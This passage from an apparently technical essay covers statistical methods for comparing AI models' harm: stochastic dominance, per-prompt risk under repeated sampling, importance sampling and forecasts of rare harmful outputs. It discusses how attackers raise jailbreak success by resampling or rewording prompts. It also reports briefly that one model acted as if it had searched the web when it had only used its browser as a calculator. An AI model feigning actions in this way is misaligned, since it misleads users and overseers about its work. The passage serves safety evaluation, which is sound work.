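where σ² is the variance of one score and ρ is the correlation between any two. In the jailbreak example ρ is only about 0.001, which an evaluator comparing pairs of responses would probably dismiss. But with n at a million it multiplies the variance by nearly 1,000. An evaluator who measures the pooled distribution and multiplies by traffic gets the expected total right and the risk badly wrong, and one who happens to run the tests in a quiet month will see no severity-4 responses at all.

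### Harms too large to offset

The long-run argument also fails when one event can outweigh everything else. Suppose the failures are again independent, but each use of A also has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe with a severity of 10 million units. This raises A's average by 0.01 to 0.0535, which is still below B's 0.0705.

Over a million uses, A's expected total harm is 53,500, but no actual deployment will have a total near that figure. There is a 99.9% chance of no catastrophe and a total around 43,500; otherwise the total is more than 10 million. The averages don't separate by three standard deviations until about three billion uses, by which point the developer should expect to have had three catastrophes. If a single catastrophe would end the deployment, or something much larger, there will be no later uses to average over.

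The average can still be right for an evaluator who considers a catastrophe exactly 10 million times as bad as a severity-1 response and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of it in exchange for less everyday harm. But that evaluator is relying on a judgement about how bad a catastrophe is and can't appeal to the law of large numbers. Bounded scales hide this issue because a judge whose scale stops at 4 would record the catastrophe as a 4, which would barely change A's average.

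### Adding independent background noise

In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) observe that a person choosing between two gambles usually faces other risks at the same time, such as unemployment or a fall in house prices. They study what happens when the same independent risk is added to both gambles, and their main result links dominance to the average. Applied to harm, it says that if H_A and H_B are harm scores with finite averages and A's average is lower, then there is a random quantity Z, independent of both, such that H_A + Z dominates H_B + Z in first order. If A's average is equal or higher, no such Z exists.

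To see why, write f for the density of Z. The gap between the two exceedance curves after adding the noise is

S_{B+Z}(s) − S_{A+Z}(s) = ∫ [S_B(t) − S_A(t)]·f(s − t) dt.

So the new gap at each level is a weighted sum of the old gaps. The old gaps add up to the difference in averages, which is positive. If the noise spreads its weight evenly enough, the new gap is also positive. The hard part is finding one noise distribution that works at every level, including the far tails.

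We can do this by hand for A and B in the four-model table. Per 10,000 responses, B's curve minus A's is 300 between severities 0 and 1, zero between 1 and 2, −25 between 2 and 3, and −5 between 3 and 4. Let the noise Z follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose density falls by a factor of e (about 2.72) per unit on both sides of zero. The worst place for A is far out in the upper tail, where the noise gives the −25 interval e² times the weight of the 300 interval, and the −5 interval e³ times. Since 25e² + 5e³ is about 285, less than 300, B's curve stays above A's after the noise is added. A plus noise therefore dominates B plus noise in first order, although A alone does not dominate B. Any Laplace noise with a scale of at least 0.98 gives the same result.

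Normal noise never produces dominance for this pair, however large its standard deviation. In the tail of a normal distribution, the ratio of the density at one point to the density three units further out grows without limit, so the −5 eventually outweighs the 300. With a standard deviation of 10, the curves cross at about 104, more than ten standard deviations out.

Pomatto and colleagues prove that the noise needs an unbounded range and thick tails whenever the option with the better average can't match the other's best possible outcome. The same argument applies to worst outcomes. If Z had a largest value, A's total could reach 4 plus that value and B's only 3 plus it, so A could not dominate. The tails must be thick because of evaluators with the loss function e^(th), where h is harm and t is large. Such an evaluator prefers B because A can reach severity 4 and B can't. If the average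 of e^(tZ) is finite, adding the noise multiplies both expected losses by that average, so the evaluator still prefers B. A can therefore dominate only if the average of e^(tZ) is infinite for some t.

Their general construction starts with a normally distributed quantity and, with a small probability, adds one or more independent terms that create the thick tail. They calculate how much of this background risk makes taking a gamble dominate refusing it. For a gamble that pays $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough, and about 99% of that risk is plain normal noise. For a gamble that pays $100 or loses $50, $4,551 is enough.

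A further theorem gives one noise distribution that works for every pair of gambles within a fixed range whose averages differ by at least a fixed amount. For a scale from 0 to 4 and a difference in averages of 0.027, as between A and B, its formula gives a standard deviation of about 3,900 severity units. The noise can be much smaller when the two distributions are known. Laplace noise designed for A and B needs a standard deviation of only about 1.4.

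The theorem's strength and its limits both come from how the noise changes evaluators' preferences. The evaluator with a cubic cost prefers B when looking at the models alone. With Laplace noise of scale 1, the expected cost of H + Z is the average of H³ plus six times the average of H. This is 0.4365 for A and 0.5625 for B, so the evaluator now prefers A. Averaging over many background levels makes the cost function closer to a straight line, and an evaluator with a nearly straight cost function prefers the model with the lower average harm.

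Without the noise, evaluators who use the exponential cost e^(th) prefer B to A when t is above about 1.02. With it, the expected cost is infinite for both models once t reaches 1, so these evaluators can no longer compare the models. Dominance requires agreement only among evaluators whose expected costs are well defined, so the noise excludes some of the people who cared most about severity 4. Pomatto and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They point out that economists commonly assume utility functions that grow no faster than a polynomial, and that many standard distributions have tails of the required kind.

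They also show that a measure that gives each model one number must be the average if it assigns a guaranteed harm of 1 the value 1, never contradicts first-order dominance, and adds up across independent risks. If A's average harm is lower than B's, we can choose independent noise Z that makes A + Z dominate B + Z. The measure must then rank A + Z no worse than B + Z. Because it adds up, the value of Z cancels, so it must also rank A no worse than B.

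The worst-share average meets the first two conditions and fails the third. The worst 0.1% of single responses from A average 3.50, but the worst 0.1% of totals for two independent responses average about 4.09, not 7, because two severe failures rarely coincide. An institution that wants to add up harm across many independent deployments therefore has a good reason to use average harm scores, but that reason no longer applies if the deployments fail together.

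When two options have equal averages, a companion theorem says that suitable noise makes the one with the smaller variance dominant in second order.

### Tarsney's theory of choice

Tarsney discovered the effect of background noise independently and built a theory of rational choice on it. Most philosophers accept that nobody should choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes that this is the only requirement, so a person may choose any option that no other option dominates in first order. This seems far too permissive, because it would allow someone to choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. He replies that people who care about the total value in the world are deeply uncertain about how much value it contains apart from their own choice, and that this uncertainty acts as the background noise Z.

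He gives a sufficient condition that is easy to check. Divide the total area where one option's curve is better by the total area where it is worse. If this ratio is greater than the largest factor by which the background density can change over the range of possible differences, the option dominates. For A and B the ratio is 300 to 30, or 10, over a range of four units. Laplace noise meets the condition if its scale is above about 1.74. (The exact limit was 0.98, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

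With realistic background uncertainty, the stochastic dominance requirement becomes very close to maximising expected value. In one of Tarsney's examples, an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives, so its expected value is positive when p is above 25%. Tarsney assumes that the background value follows a Laplace distribution, with a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero, and finds that the option dominates doing nothing once p is above about 25.2%.

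Expected value and stochastic dominance lead to different conclusions when the case for an option depends on a tiny probability of a large gain. If the possible gain is 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected value is positive once p exceeds 0.025%, but dominance requires about 0.3%, more than ten times as much. Tarsney proves that there is always a probability below which no prize is large enough to make an option dominant. When the alternative is a sure gain of s, this limit is roughly s divided by the interquartile range of the background (the width of its middle half). For a sure gain of ten lives and an interquartile range of a billion lives, the limit is about one in 100 million.

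The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Suppose one model causes slightly more everyday harm than another but slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Its expected harm may be far lower. On Tarsney's view, though, safety evaluators would have to prefer it only if it lowers that chance by more than the limit, no matter how bad the catastrophe is. Below the limit, they may choose either model.

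Tarsney argues that people do have background uncertainty of the right kind, mainly because no one knows how large the universe is or how many beings with welfare it contains. A prior that cosmologists use for the curvature of the universe implies a distribution for its volume with tails much heavier than exponential. He also points out that giving any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution makes a person's overall distribution heavy-tailed.

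### Objections to relying on the background

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to replace expected value entirely with dominance, because dominance gives no ranking when neither option dominates. His title gives dominance a smaller role, as a backup for when expected values fail. Without background noise, Tarsney's rule would indeed let an evaluator choose freely between A and B, or between B and D, even though D's average harm is less than half of B's.

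Other readers worry that the theory demands too much. A commenter on the forum post *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems* expected an argument against betting on tiny probabilities of vast gains, but found that the proposed resolution could recommend such bets. Tarsney anticipates this objection and acknowledges that, with enough background uncertainty, gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of success can become dominant. He answers that the case for never choosing a dominated option is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about such gambles, and that the result would be a discovery about the gambles. His reply is fair if the background uncertainty has the shape he describes. But someone who doubts the conclusion could just as reasonably doubt that assumption, since nobody can check the far tail of a distribution for the value of the universe.

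Infinite values cause more trouble, and the universe may well be infinite. Tarsney says little about this case except that expected value handles it no better. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, uses counterexamples to argue that the usual formulation of dominance is wrong when values are infinite or when some outcomes cannot be compared, although he thinks the underlying idea is sound.

The theorem requires the background to be independent of the choice of model, which may not hold in practice. A model's failures might help attackers who also cause harm by other means, or a widely deployed model might fail in the same months that other things go wrong. In either case, the background depends on which model people use, and the theorem doesn't apply.

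The other difficulty is that the result depends on whether the cost function applies to total harm or to each response. The cubic evaluator switched from B to A because it cubed the sum of the model's harm and the background harm. An evaluator who judges each response separately, so that full instructions for an attack always count as 64 units, can cancel the background from both sides and will still prefer B. Most people who read a safety report are probably closer to this second evaluator. If a developer could count the background, it could claim first-order dominance for any model with a lower average, provided the noise was large enough and had the right tails. A would qualify even though it gave exactly as many severity-4 responses as before.

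## What changes when each prompt is sampled many times?

The dominance examples so far have compared the harm scores of single responses, but the same definitions apply to per-prompt risk, q. If we pick a prompt at random, q is a random quantity between 0 and 1, and its exceedance curve gives the share of prompts whose risk is above each level t.

Averaging 1 − (1 − q)^k, the chance of at least one harmful response in k independent attempts, over all prompts gives the share of prompts that fail at least once in k samples:

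R(k) = E[1 − (1 − q)^k].

R(1) is the mean risk, which is the ordinary harmful rate.

The expression 1 − (1 − q)^k rises with q, so it is one of the non-decreasing cost functions that all rank two models the same way when one dominates the other in first order. If A dominates B in this sense, then for every k, A fails on no more prompts than B.

Second-order dominance gives no such guarantee, because it covers only convex costs, and the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is concave in q. Its slope, k(1 − q)^(k−1), falls as q rises whenever k is at least 2. For example, raising a prompt's risk per attempt from 0 to 10% raises its chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts from 0 to 88%, but raising the risk from 10% to 20% adds only 11 percentage points.

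Two constructed models show how much this can matter. Model E has a 10% risk on a tenth of prompts and no risk on the rest, while model F has a 0.5% risk on every prompt. The mean risk is 1% for E and 0.5% for F. F also dominates E in second order, because its expected risk in excess of t is lower for every threshold t from 0 up to 0.1. That excess is 0.005 − t for F up to t = 0.005 and zero beyond, and 0.01 − 0.1t for E up to t = 0.1.

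| Samples per prompt | Prompts on which E fails at least once | Prompts on which F fails at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| 17 | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| 18 | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 99.3% |

With 18 or more samples per prompt, F fails on more prompts than E does. E can fail on at most a tenth of the prompts, no matter how many times each is sampled.

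The formula for expected cost explains the reversal. Applied to R(k), it gives

R(k) = ∫₀¹ k(1 − t)^(k−1) S(t) dt,

a weighted average of the heights of the exceedance curve. At k = 1 all risk levels have equal weight. At k = 1,000, 99.3% of the weight lies below t = 0.005, where F's curve is at 100% and E's is at 10%. Repeated sampling makes the comparison depend on how many prompts have any appreciable risk, and hardly at all on how high the largest risks are.

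When two models have the same mean risk, second-order dominance even ranks them in the wrong order. The dominant model's risk is spread more evenly over prompts, and a concave function has a higher average when its input is less spread out. The dominant model therefore fails on more prompts at every k of 2 or more.

R(k) is no higher for A than for B at any k if the area under A's exceedance curve from 0 to t is no larger than the area under B's for every t. This test was wrong for severity, but it is appropriate when an attacker needs only one success. It doesn't rank E and F, because F's area is larger up to t = 5% and E's is larger after that.

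### When one harmful response is enough

Suppose people send each of 1,000 prompts 1,000 times. Model E gives about 10,000 harmful responses, all to 100 of the prompts. Model F gives about 5,000, spread over about 993 prompts.

If each prompt asks for a different piece of dangerous information, one usable response per prompt causes most of the harm, since the attacker can copy and share it. In that case, F has released 993 pieces and E has released 100. If the prompts are instead questions from people in distress, and each response goes to a different person, the total number of harmful responses matters, and F harms half as many people as E.

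Most misuse is probably closer to the first case. An attacker who gets one correct set of instructions among 200 responses still has to recognise it, which is easy for a script that either runs or crashes but hard for a procedure the attacker can't test. Developers can also limit k by suspending accounts that keep sending refused requests. Concentrated risk is also easier to find. Sampling a prompt 44 times has a 99% chance of exposing it if it is one of E's dangerous prompts, but only a 20% chance if it is one of F's. A developer who fixes whatever its tests find would therefore improve E much faster than F.

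The attacker may also try a new prompt each time instead of repeating one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures for a deployment where n prompts are drawn from a distribution. The worst-query risk is the highest per-prompt risk among the n. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, which is a point on the exceedance curve. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful response when each of the n prompts is asked once.

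| Measure | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk among 100 random prompts | 10% (almost certainly) | 0.5% |
| Share of prompts with a risk above 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance of any harmful response when 100 random prompts are each asked once | 63% | 39% |
| Share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 samples each | 10% | 39% |

F is safer on the first three measures and more harmful on the last. For n prompts drawn independently, the expected aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − m)^n, where m is the mean risk, so the mean ranks the models correctly at every n. It can misrank them only when someone samples the same prompt repeatedly.

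### Ten thousand samples per prompt

Angell and colleagues show that real models' risks are not all close to 0 or 1. If they were, a second sample would add little, and the constructed models would have little practical relevance. The table gives the paper's results for all five models on requests without any jailbreak.

| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
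|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of prompts | 99.5% of prompts |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The shares rise by factors of 6 to 60, but the order of the models hardly changes. Ranking them by their greedy responses would have led to no outright mistakes at 10,000 samples.

The exception is the pair that ties. According to the paper, Llama-3.1-8B (misnamed "Llama-3.2-8B" in one sentence) gives harmful responses to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per prompt. This fits a smaller test in the same paper, in which Llama failed on 11% of a subset of 100 requests and Qwen on 17%, with 100 samples per request. Qwen seems to have more prompts with a risk of around one in a hundred, and Llama more with a risk of one in several thousand. If these differences are not sampling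 noise, the exceedance curves for per-prompt risk cross, so neither model dominates the other in first order.

Judge errors can distort these figures more than an ordinary average, because they accumulate over repeated samples as real failures do. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 barely affects a harmful rate, but over 10,000 samples per prompt it would flag at least one response for 63% of safe prompts. If the judge erred equally often on every model's responses, its error rate could not be much above 2 in 100,000, because Olmo failed on only 17.9% of prompts. That rate is too low to explain Llama's 74.0%. But a judge may well make more mistakes on a model that explains at length why a request is dangerous than on one that refuses in a sentence, and then part of the gap between two models would come from the judge.

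A greedy response is also a poor stand-in for a single random sample. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic runs systematically understate rare harmful outputs. They add that temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same response every time. Servers process many users' requests together, which can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then diverge. A test at temperature zero may therefore still be one draw from a distribution, though a much narrower one than at temperature 1.0.

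### Estimating a small risk with fewer samples

Even ten thousand samples give only a rough estimate of a small risk. If 10 of them are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. If none are, the true risk could still be 3 in 10,000. Few evaluators can draw many more samples than that for every prompt.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration. Write p(x) for the probability that the original model gives response x to the prompt, p′(x) for the probability under the altered model, and h(x) for the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. From k responses x₁, …, x_k of the altered model, the estimate of q is

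(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/p′(xᵢ).

Each harmful response counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. This estimate averages exactly q over repeated draws, provided the altered model can give every harmful response that the original can.

Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of responding harmfully to a prompt, and an altered version responds harmfully a tenth of the time, with every harmful response 1,000 times as likely as in the original. Among 1,000 samples from the altered version, about 100 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated risk for the original model is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the true value. Sampling directly from the original model would take over a million responses to be as precise.

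The actual reduction in sampling is smaller because the weights vary a lot from one response to another. Altering the model more makes it give more harmful responses, but these resemble the original model's responses less, and a few with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the alteration that keeps the variance low. Their estimates match those from direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many responses, and 500 samples are enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. They also tested two models on leading but harmless questions, 20 that invite flattery and 20 that invite invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

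Direct sampling can check the paper's estimates only for risks large enough to detect that way. Some of the estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, and no feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm them. An estimate may also be much too low if the altered model's samples happen to miss the kind of harmful response that the original model would give most often. I would be wary of ranking two models by how many prompts have risks below one in a million.

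The method requires the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on closed models. The experiments also leave out models that reason before they respond and multi-turn conversations, in which a user might build on a partial refusal.

### Extrapolating to more attempts

Another way to save samples is to measure R(k) at small k and predict the rest of the curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains what the prediction depends on. The chance that one prompt still hasn't failed after k attempts is (1 − q)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Yet in several published experiments, the average over many prompts shrank much more slowly, following a power law.

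The explanation is that prompts with moderate risks fail early, and the prompts that remain have risks close to zero. If the density of q near zero is approximately C·q^(b−1), for positive constants C and b, then for large k

1 − R(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is just another constant. With b = 1, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of prompts still holding out to a tenth. With b = 0.3, they reduce it only to a half. So at a large enough number of attempts the model with the smaller b is safer, whatever the two models' mean risks. The riskiest prompts don't affect the comparison at all.

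*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the theorem with a second case. If the density falls towards zero fast enough that almost no prompts have a tiny risk, the share of prompts with no failure yet shrinks faster than any power law in k. Schaeffer and colleagues had already seen an example in data on 159 harmful prompts. That share followed a power law for most of the models under attack, but Llama 3 8B failed on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed.

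Neither case covers model E, which has exactly zero risk on 90% of prompts. A real model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some positive probability, so its risk on a prompt is never exactly zero. The practical question is whether an attacker could make enough attempts for the risk to show up.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the idea into a forecast. They assume that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters α and β. The parameter α plays the role of b. After fitting it to n samples per prompt, they predict the share of prompts that fail within a larger number N:

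R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n))·(n/N)^α.

Using 100 samples per prompt, this method predicts the share at 1,000 samples with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

Under the formula, two models that tie at one sampling budget can differ widely at another. If both have failed on 40% of prompts after 100 samples, and α is 0.4 for one and 0.1 for the other, the forecasts at 1,000 samples are 76% and 52%. Feng and colleagues observed a reversal between two methods of attacking GPT-4.1-mini, where the method with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate after 15. Because both methods were used on the same model, this doesn't show how often models change places. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted parameters would change with a different set of prompts.

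### Rewording the request

Repeating a prompt word for word is the simplest way to use k attempts. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings of each request, without trying to make them more persuasive. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings.

Many rewordings changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst wording. On the 100-request subset, with 100 samples each, switching from the original wording to the one with the highest estimated risk raised the share of failing requests from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. These figures assume an attacker who has already searched the 25 wordings for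 the worst one.

An attacker who doesn't search for a weak wording still does at least as well by rephrasing a request as by repeating it. Let m be the average risk over the wordings of one request. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it k times succeeds with probability E[1 − (1 − q)^k]. One who picks a new wording at random each time succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − m)^k, which is never lower because 1 − (1 − q)^k is concave in q. The difference is large when a few wordings carry most of the risk, as they often do here. If E's and F's prompts were all wordings of a single request, 18 new wordings would succeed against E with probability about 17%, compared with 9% against F, and F would be safer against rephrasing at every k. Which model is safer can therefore depend on whether attackers repeat a wording or rephrase it.

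Evaluators can also use the estimates for individual wordings to forecast risks on wordings they haven't tested. If a share G(τ) of evaluated prompts has a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts from the same distribution exceeds τ is about 1 − G(τ)^n. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new prompts include at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70% and found the forecasts reliable. This is a fairly easy test, since a random split of the rewordings would put versions of most requests in both groups. The method also forecasts zero chance of exceeding any τ above the highest risk in the evaluation set, even though new prompts could exceed it.

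### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Jones and colleagues address that last problem with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method first converts each per-prompt risk to a score,

ψ = −log(−log q),

which stretches out the differences between small probabilities. It then takes the ten prompts with the highest scores and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

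The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log q by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻³. In base 10, −log q falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is then 2.25, a risk of 0.56%, and the forecast for one in a million is about 1.27, a risk of 5.4%. An evaluator who tested 1,000 prompts and found none with a risk much above one in 1,000 would therefore expect a deployment with a million prompts to include one that fails about once in 18 attempts.

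Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, long since superseded, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the data. Of Jones and colleagues' forecasts, 72% were within one order of magnitude and 34% were too low, whereas the log-normal method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The advantage was much larger for behaviour frequency, where average errors were about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method.

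In most of these tests, q was the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful response. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which estimated the risk from repeated samples, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. The experiments also found cases where the aggregate risk was high even though no single prompt had a high risk, as with model F.

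An error of one or two orders of magnitude may be tolerable for a warning about one model, but it can easily reverse a comparison between two. It would help if the errors were alike for both models, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that they can differ. The paper splits the forecast's error into several parts. One is noise that behaves the same way for every model, up to scale, and tends to make the forecast too high. Another comes from curvature, since the tail of a model's scores may not follow a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. A third arises when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

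In one of their experiments, one kind of prompt makes up 0.32% of traffic. A set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no prompts of that kind, in which case a line fitted to the 44 scores cannot reveal it. A set of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one.

They then tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset, and defined risk as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The largest model they trained has 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows yet whether this works on frontier models. For comparing existing models, the consistent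 underestimates on natural prompts matter more than the remedy, because a model whose dangerous prompts are rare and unlike the others will look safer than it is.

### Forecasting the count

OpenAI has tested a forecast on much newer models for the case where the count matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and had the new model write the next response. They used the share of responses that contained misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release. The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases.

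The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, OpenAI predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the disallowed-content categories the figure was 92%, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2.

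This design takes one response from each of many conversations, so it estimates the mean risk but gives almost no information about how the risk is distributed over prompts. The mean is the right quantity for total harm from ordinary use. But an attacker who repeats one prompt 1,000 times faces a different distribution, and a model could improve on all of OpenAI's rates while failing on more prompts when each is repeated, as F does compared with E.

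Rare failures make even the mean hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance of missing it is about 90%. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias, which is importance sampling applied to prompts instead of responses. This would still miss failures that depend on an ability the old model lacked, because no earlier conversation would have required it.

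## How can dominance be tested on a finite sample?

A real evaluation gives only a sample from each model, not exact probabilities like those in the four-model table. Even two samples from the same model will usually have slightly different exceedance curves, so to claim dominance, the evaluator needs evidence that the differences between the sample curves are not just due to chance.

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis when the data would be very unlikely if that hypothesis were true. Rejecting the dominance null, which states that one model dominates the other, shows that dominance fails somewhere. A test can instead establish dominance by rejecting the non-dominance null, which states that dominance fails somewhere.

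Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, illustrate the difference between rejecting dominance and rejecting non-dominance with an outcome that takes only three values. Suppose a judge grades responses as harmless, mild or severe, and we want to test whether D is safer than A. We estimate two gaps: how much more often A's responses have any harm, and how much more often they are severe. We can reject dominance only if at least one gap is clearly negative, and non-dominance only if both are clearly positive. If one is clearly positive and the other is close to zero, we can reject neither, and the question stays open.

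Most tests in the economics literature use dominance as the null hypothesis. Davidson and Duclos attribute this to convention and convenience, and point out that such tests can reject dominance but never establish it.

### Testing the dominance null

McFadden's test of 1989 uses the largest gap between the sample curves. For the null that A dominates B, the statistic is

G = max over t of [Ŝ_A(t) − Ŝ_B(t)],

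where the hats mark sample curves. If A dominates B, the true gap is never positive, so a large G is evidence against the null. The test must allow for the case where the null is true but large values of G are most likely, which is when the two distributions are identical. With continuous scores and n independent responses from each model, the probability that G exceeds x is then about e^(−nx²). With 10,000 responses each, G has to be above 1.7 percentage points to reject at the 5% level.

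That formula is too strict for harm scores, which take only a few values and are mostly zero. Barrett and Donald (2003) find the cutoff by bootstrapping. In one version, the evaluator draws 10,000 responses with replacement from A's sample and 10,000 from B's, recomputes the gap at each severity and subtracts the gap in the original data. The subtraction makes the resamples behave as if the two models were identical. The largest remaining gap is one example of what chance alone can produce. After a thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of these largest gaps that equal or exceed the observed G.

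Linton, Maasoumi and Whang (2005) instead use subsampling, which draws many small subsets of the data without replacement, computes the statistic on each and rescales it for the smaller sample size. If dominance fails, the statistic from the full sample grows beyond what the subsets produce. Arnold and colleagues also credit Linton and his co-authors with popularising a different statistic, which squares the positive gaps and sums them over all severities, with weights that the evaluator chooses. This statistic can detect several moderate violations that a test of the largest gap might miss.

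Subsets need to be large when severe harm is rare. Arnold and colleagues used subsets of 40 observations in their simulations. At that size, 98% of subsets of A's responses would contain no severity-4 response, so a subset would give almost no information about the top of the scale.

G can also miss differences in rare harms. Of 10,000 responses from each model, 30 of A's and 5 of B's are above severity 2, a gap of 0.25 percentage points. At severity 0, where harm is much more common, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 0.5 points. A test based on G therefore would not reject the null that A dominates B (p-value around 0.2), even though A has six times as many responses above severity 2.

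The remedy is to divide each gap by its standard error:

z(t) = [Ŝ_A(t) − Ŝ_B(t)] / √{[Ŝ_A(t)(1 − Ŝ_A(t)) + Ŝ_B(t)(1 − Ŝ_B(t))] / n}.

At severity 2, z is 4.2. Testing four thresholds gives four chances of a false alarm, so the largest z should exceed 2.24 to reject at the 5% level (a Bonferroni correction, which tests each threshold at 1.25%). The test therefore rejects the null that A dominates B. It also rejects the null that B dominates A, because B has 600 responses above severity 0 and A has 300, which gives a z of 10.3. Since neither model dominates the other, their exceedance curves must cross.

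### A high p-value does not show dominance

If the test doesn't reject dominance, dominance may hold, or the sample may be too small to show that it doesn't. With 100 responses from each model, there is a 74% chance that A's sample contains nothing above severity 2. An evaluator who counted a failure to reject as proof of dominance could get that result more easily by collecting less data.

This mistake has appeared in published work on language models. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with people on two tests of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. Higher scores are better because the study measures accuracy, not safety. It used 100 runs of GPT-4o on each test, and results from 17,680 people on the original test and 9,295 on a multiracial version.

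Their null hypothesis is that dominance exists, and they write that p-values above 0.05 "support dominance by failing to reject the null". For first-order dominance of GPT-4o over people, they report p-values of 0.89 and 0.86 in the text and conclude that the results "demonstrate" dominance. In the note to their figure, they give 0.995 for both tests and call the data "consistent with" GPT-4o outperforming people. Only this more cautious wording is justified. The tests in the other direction did reject the null, with p-values below 0.001, so the study does show that people don't dominate GPT-4o.

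GPT-4o doesn't have first-order dominance over people even in the sample. On the original test, the best person scored 100% and GPT-4o's best run scored 97%. On the multiracial test, the best scores were 97% and 92%. People in the sample were therefore more likely to reach the very top scores, although GPT-4o was well ahead at most other levels. The violation may be too small to matter in practice, but first-order dominance must hold at every level. Akben and colleagues' second-order claim fits the data better, since their statistics show no violation in the sample, but a p-value of 0.91 doesn't establish it either.

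### Affirming dominance

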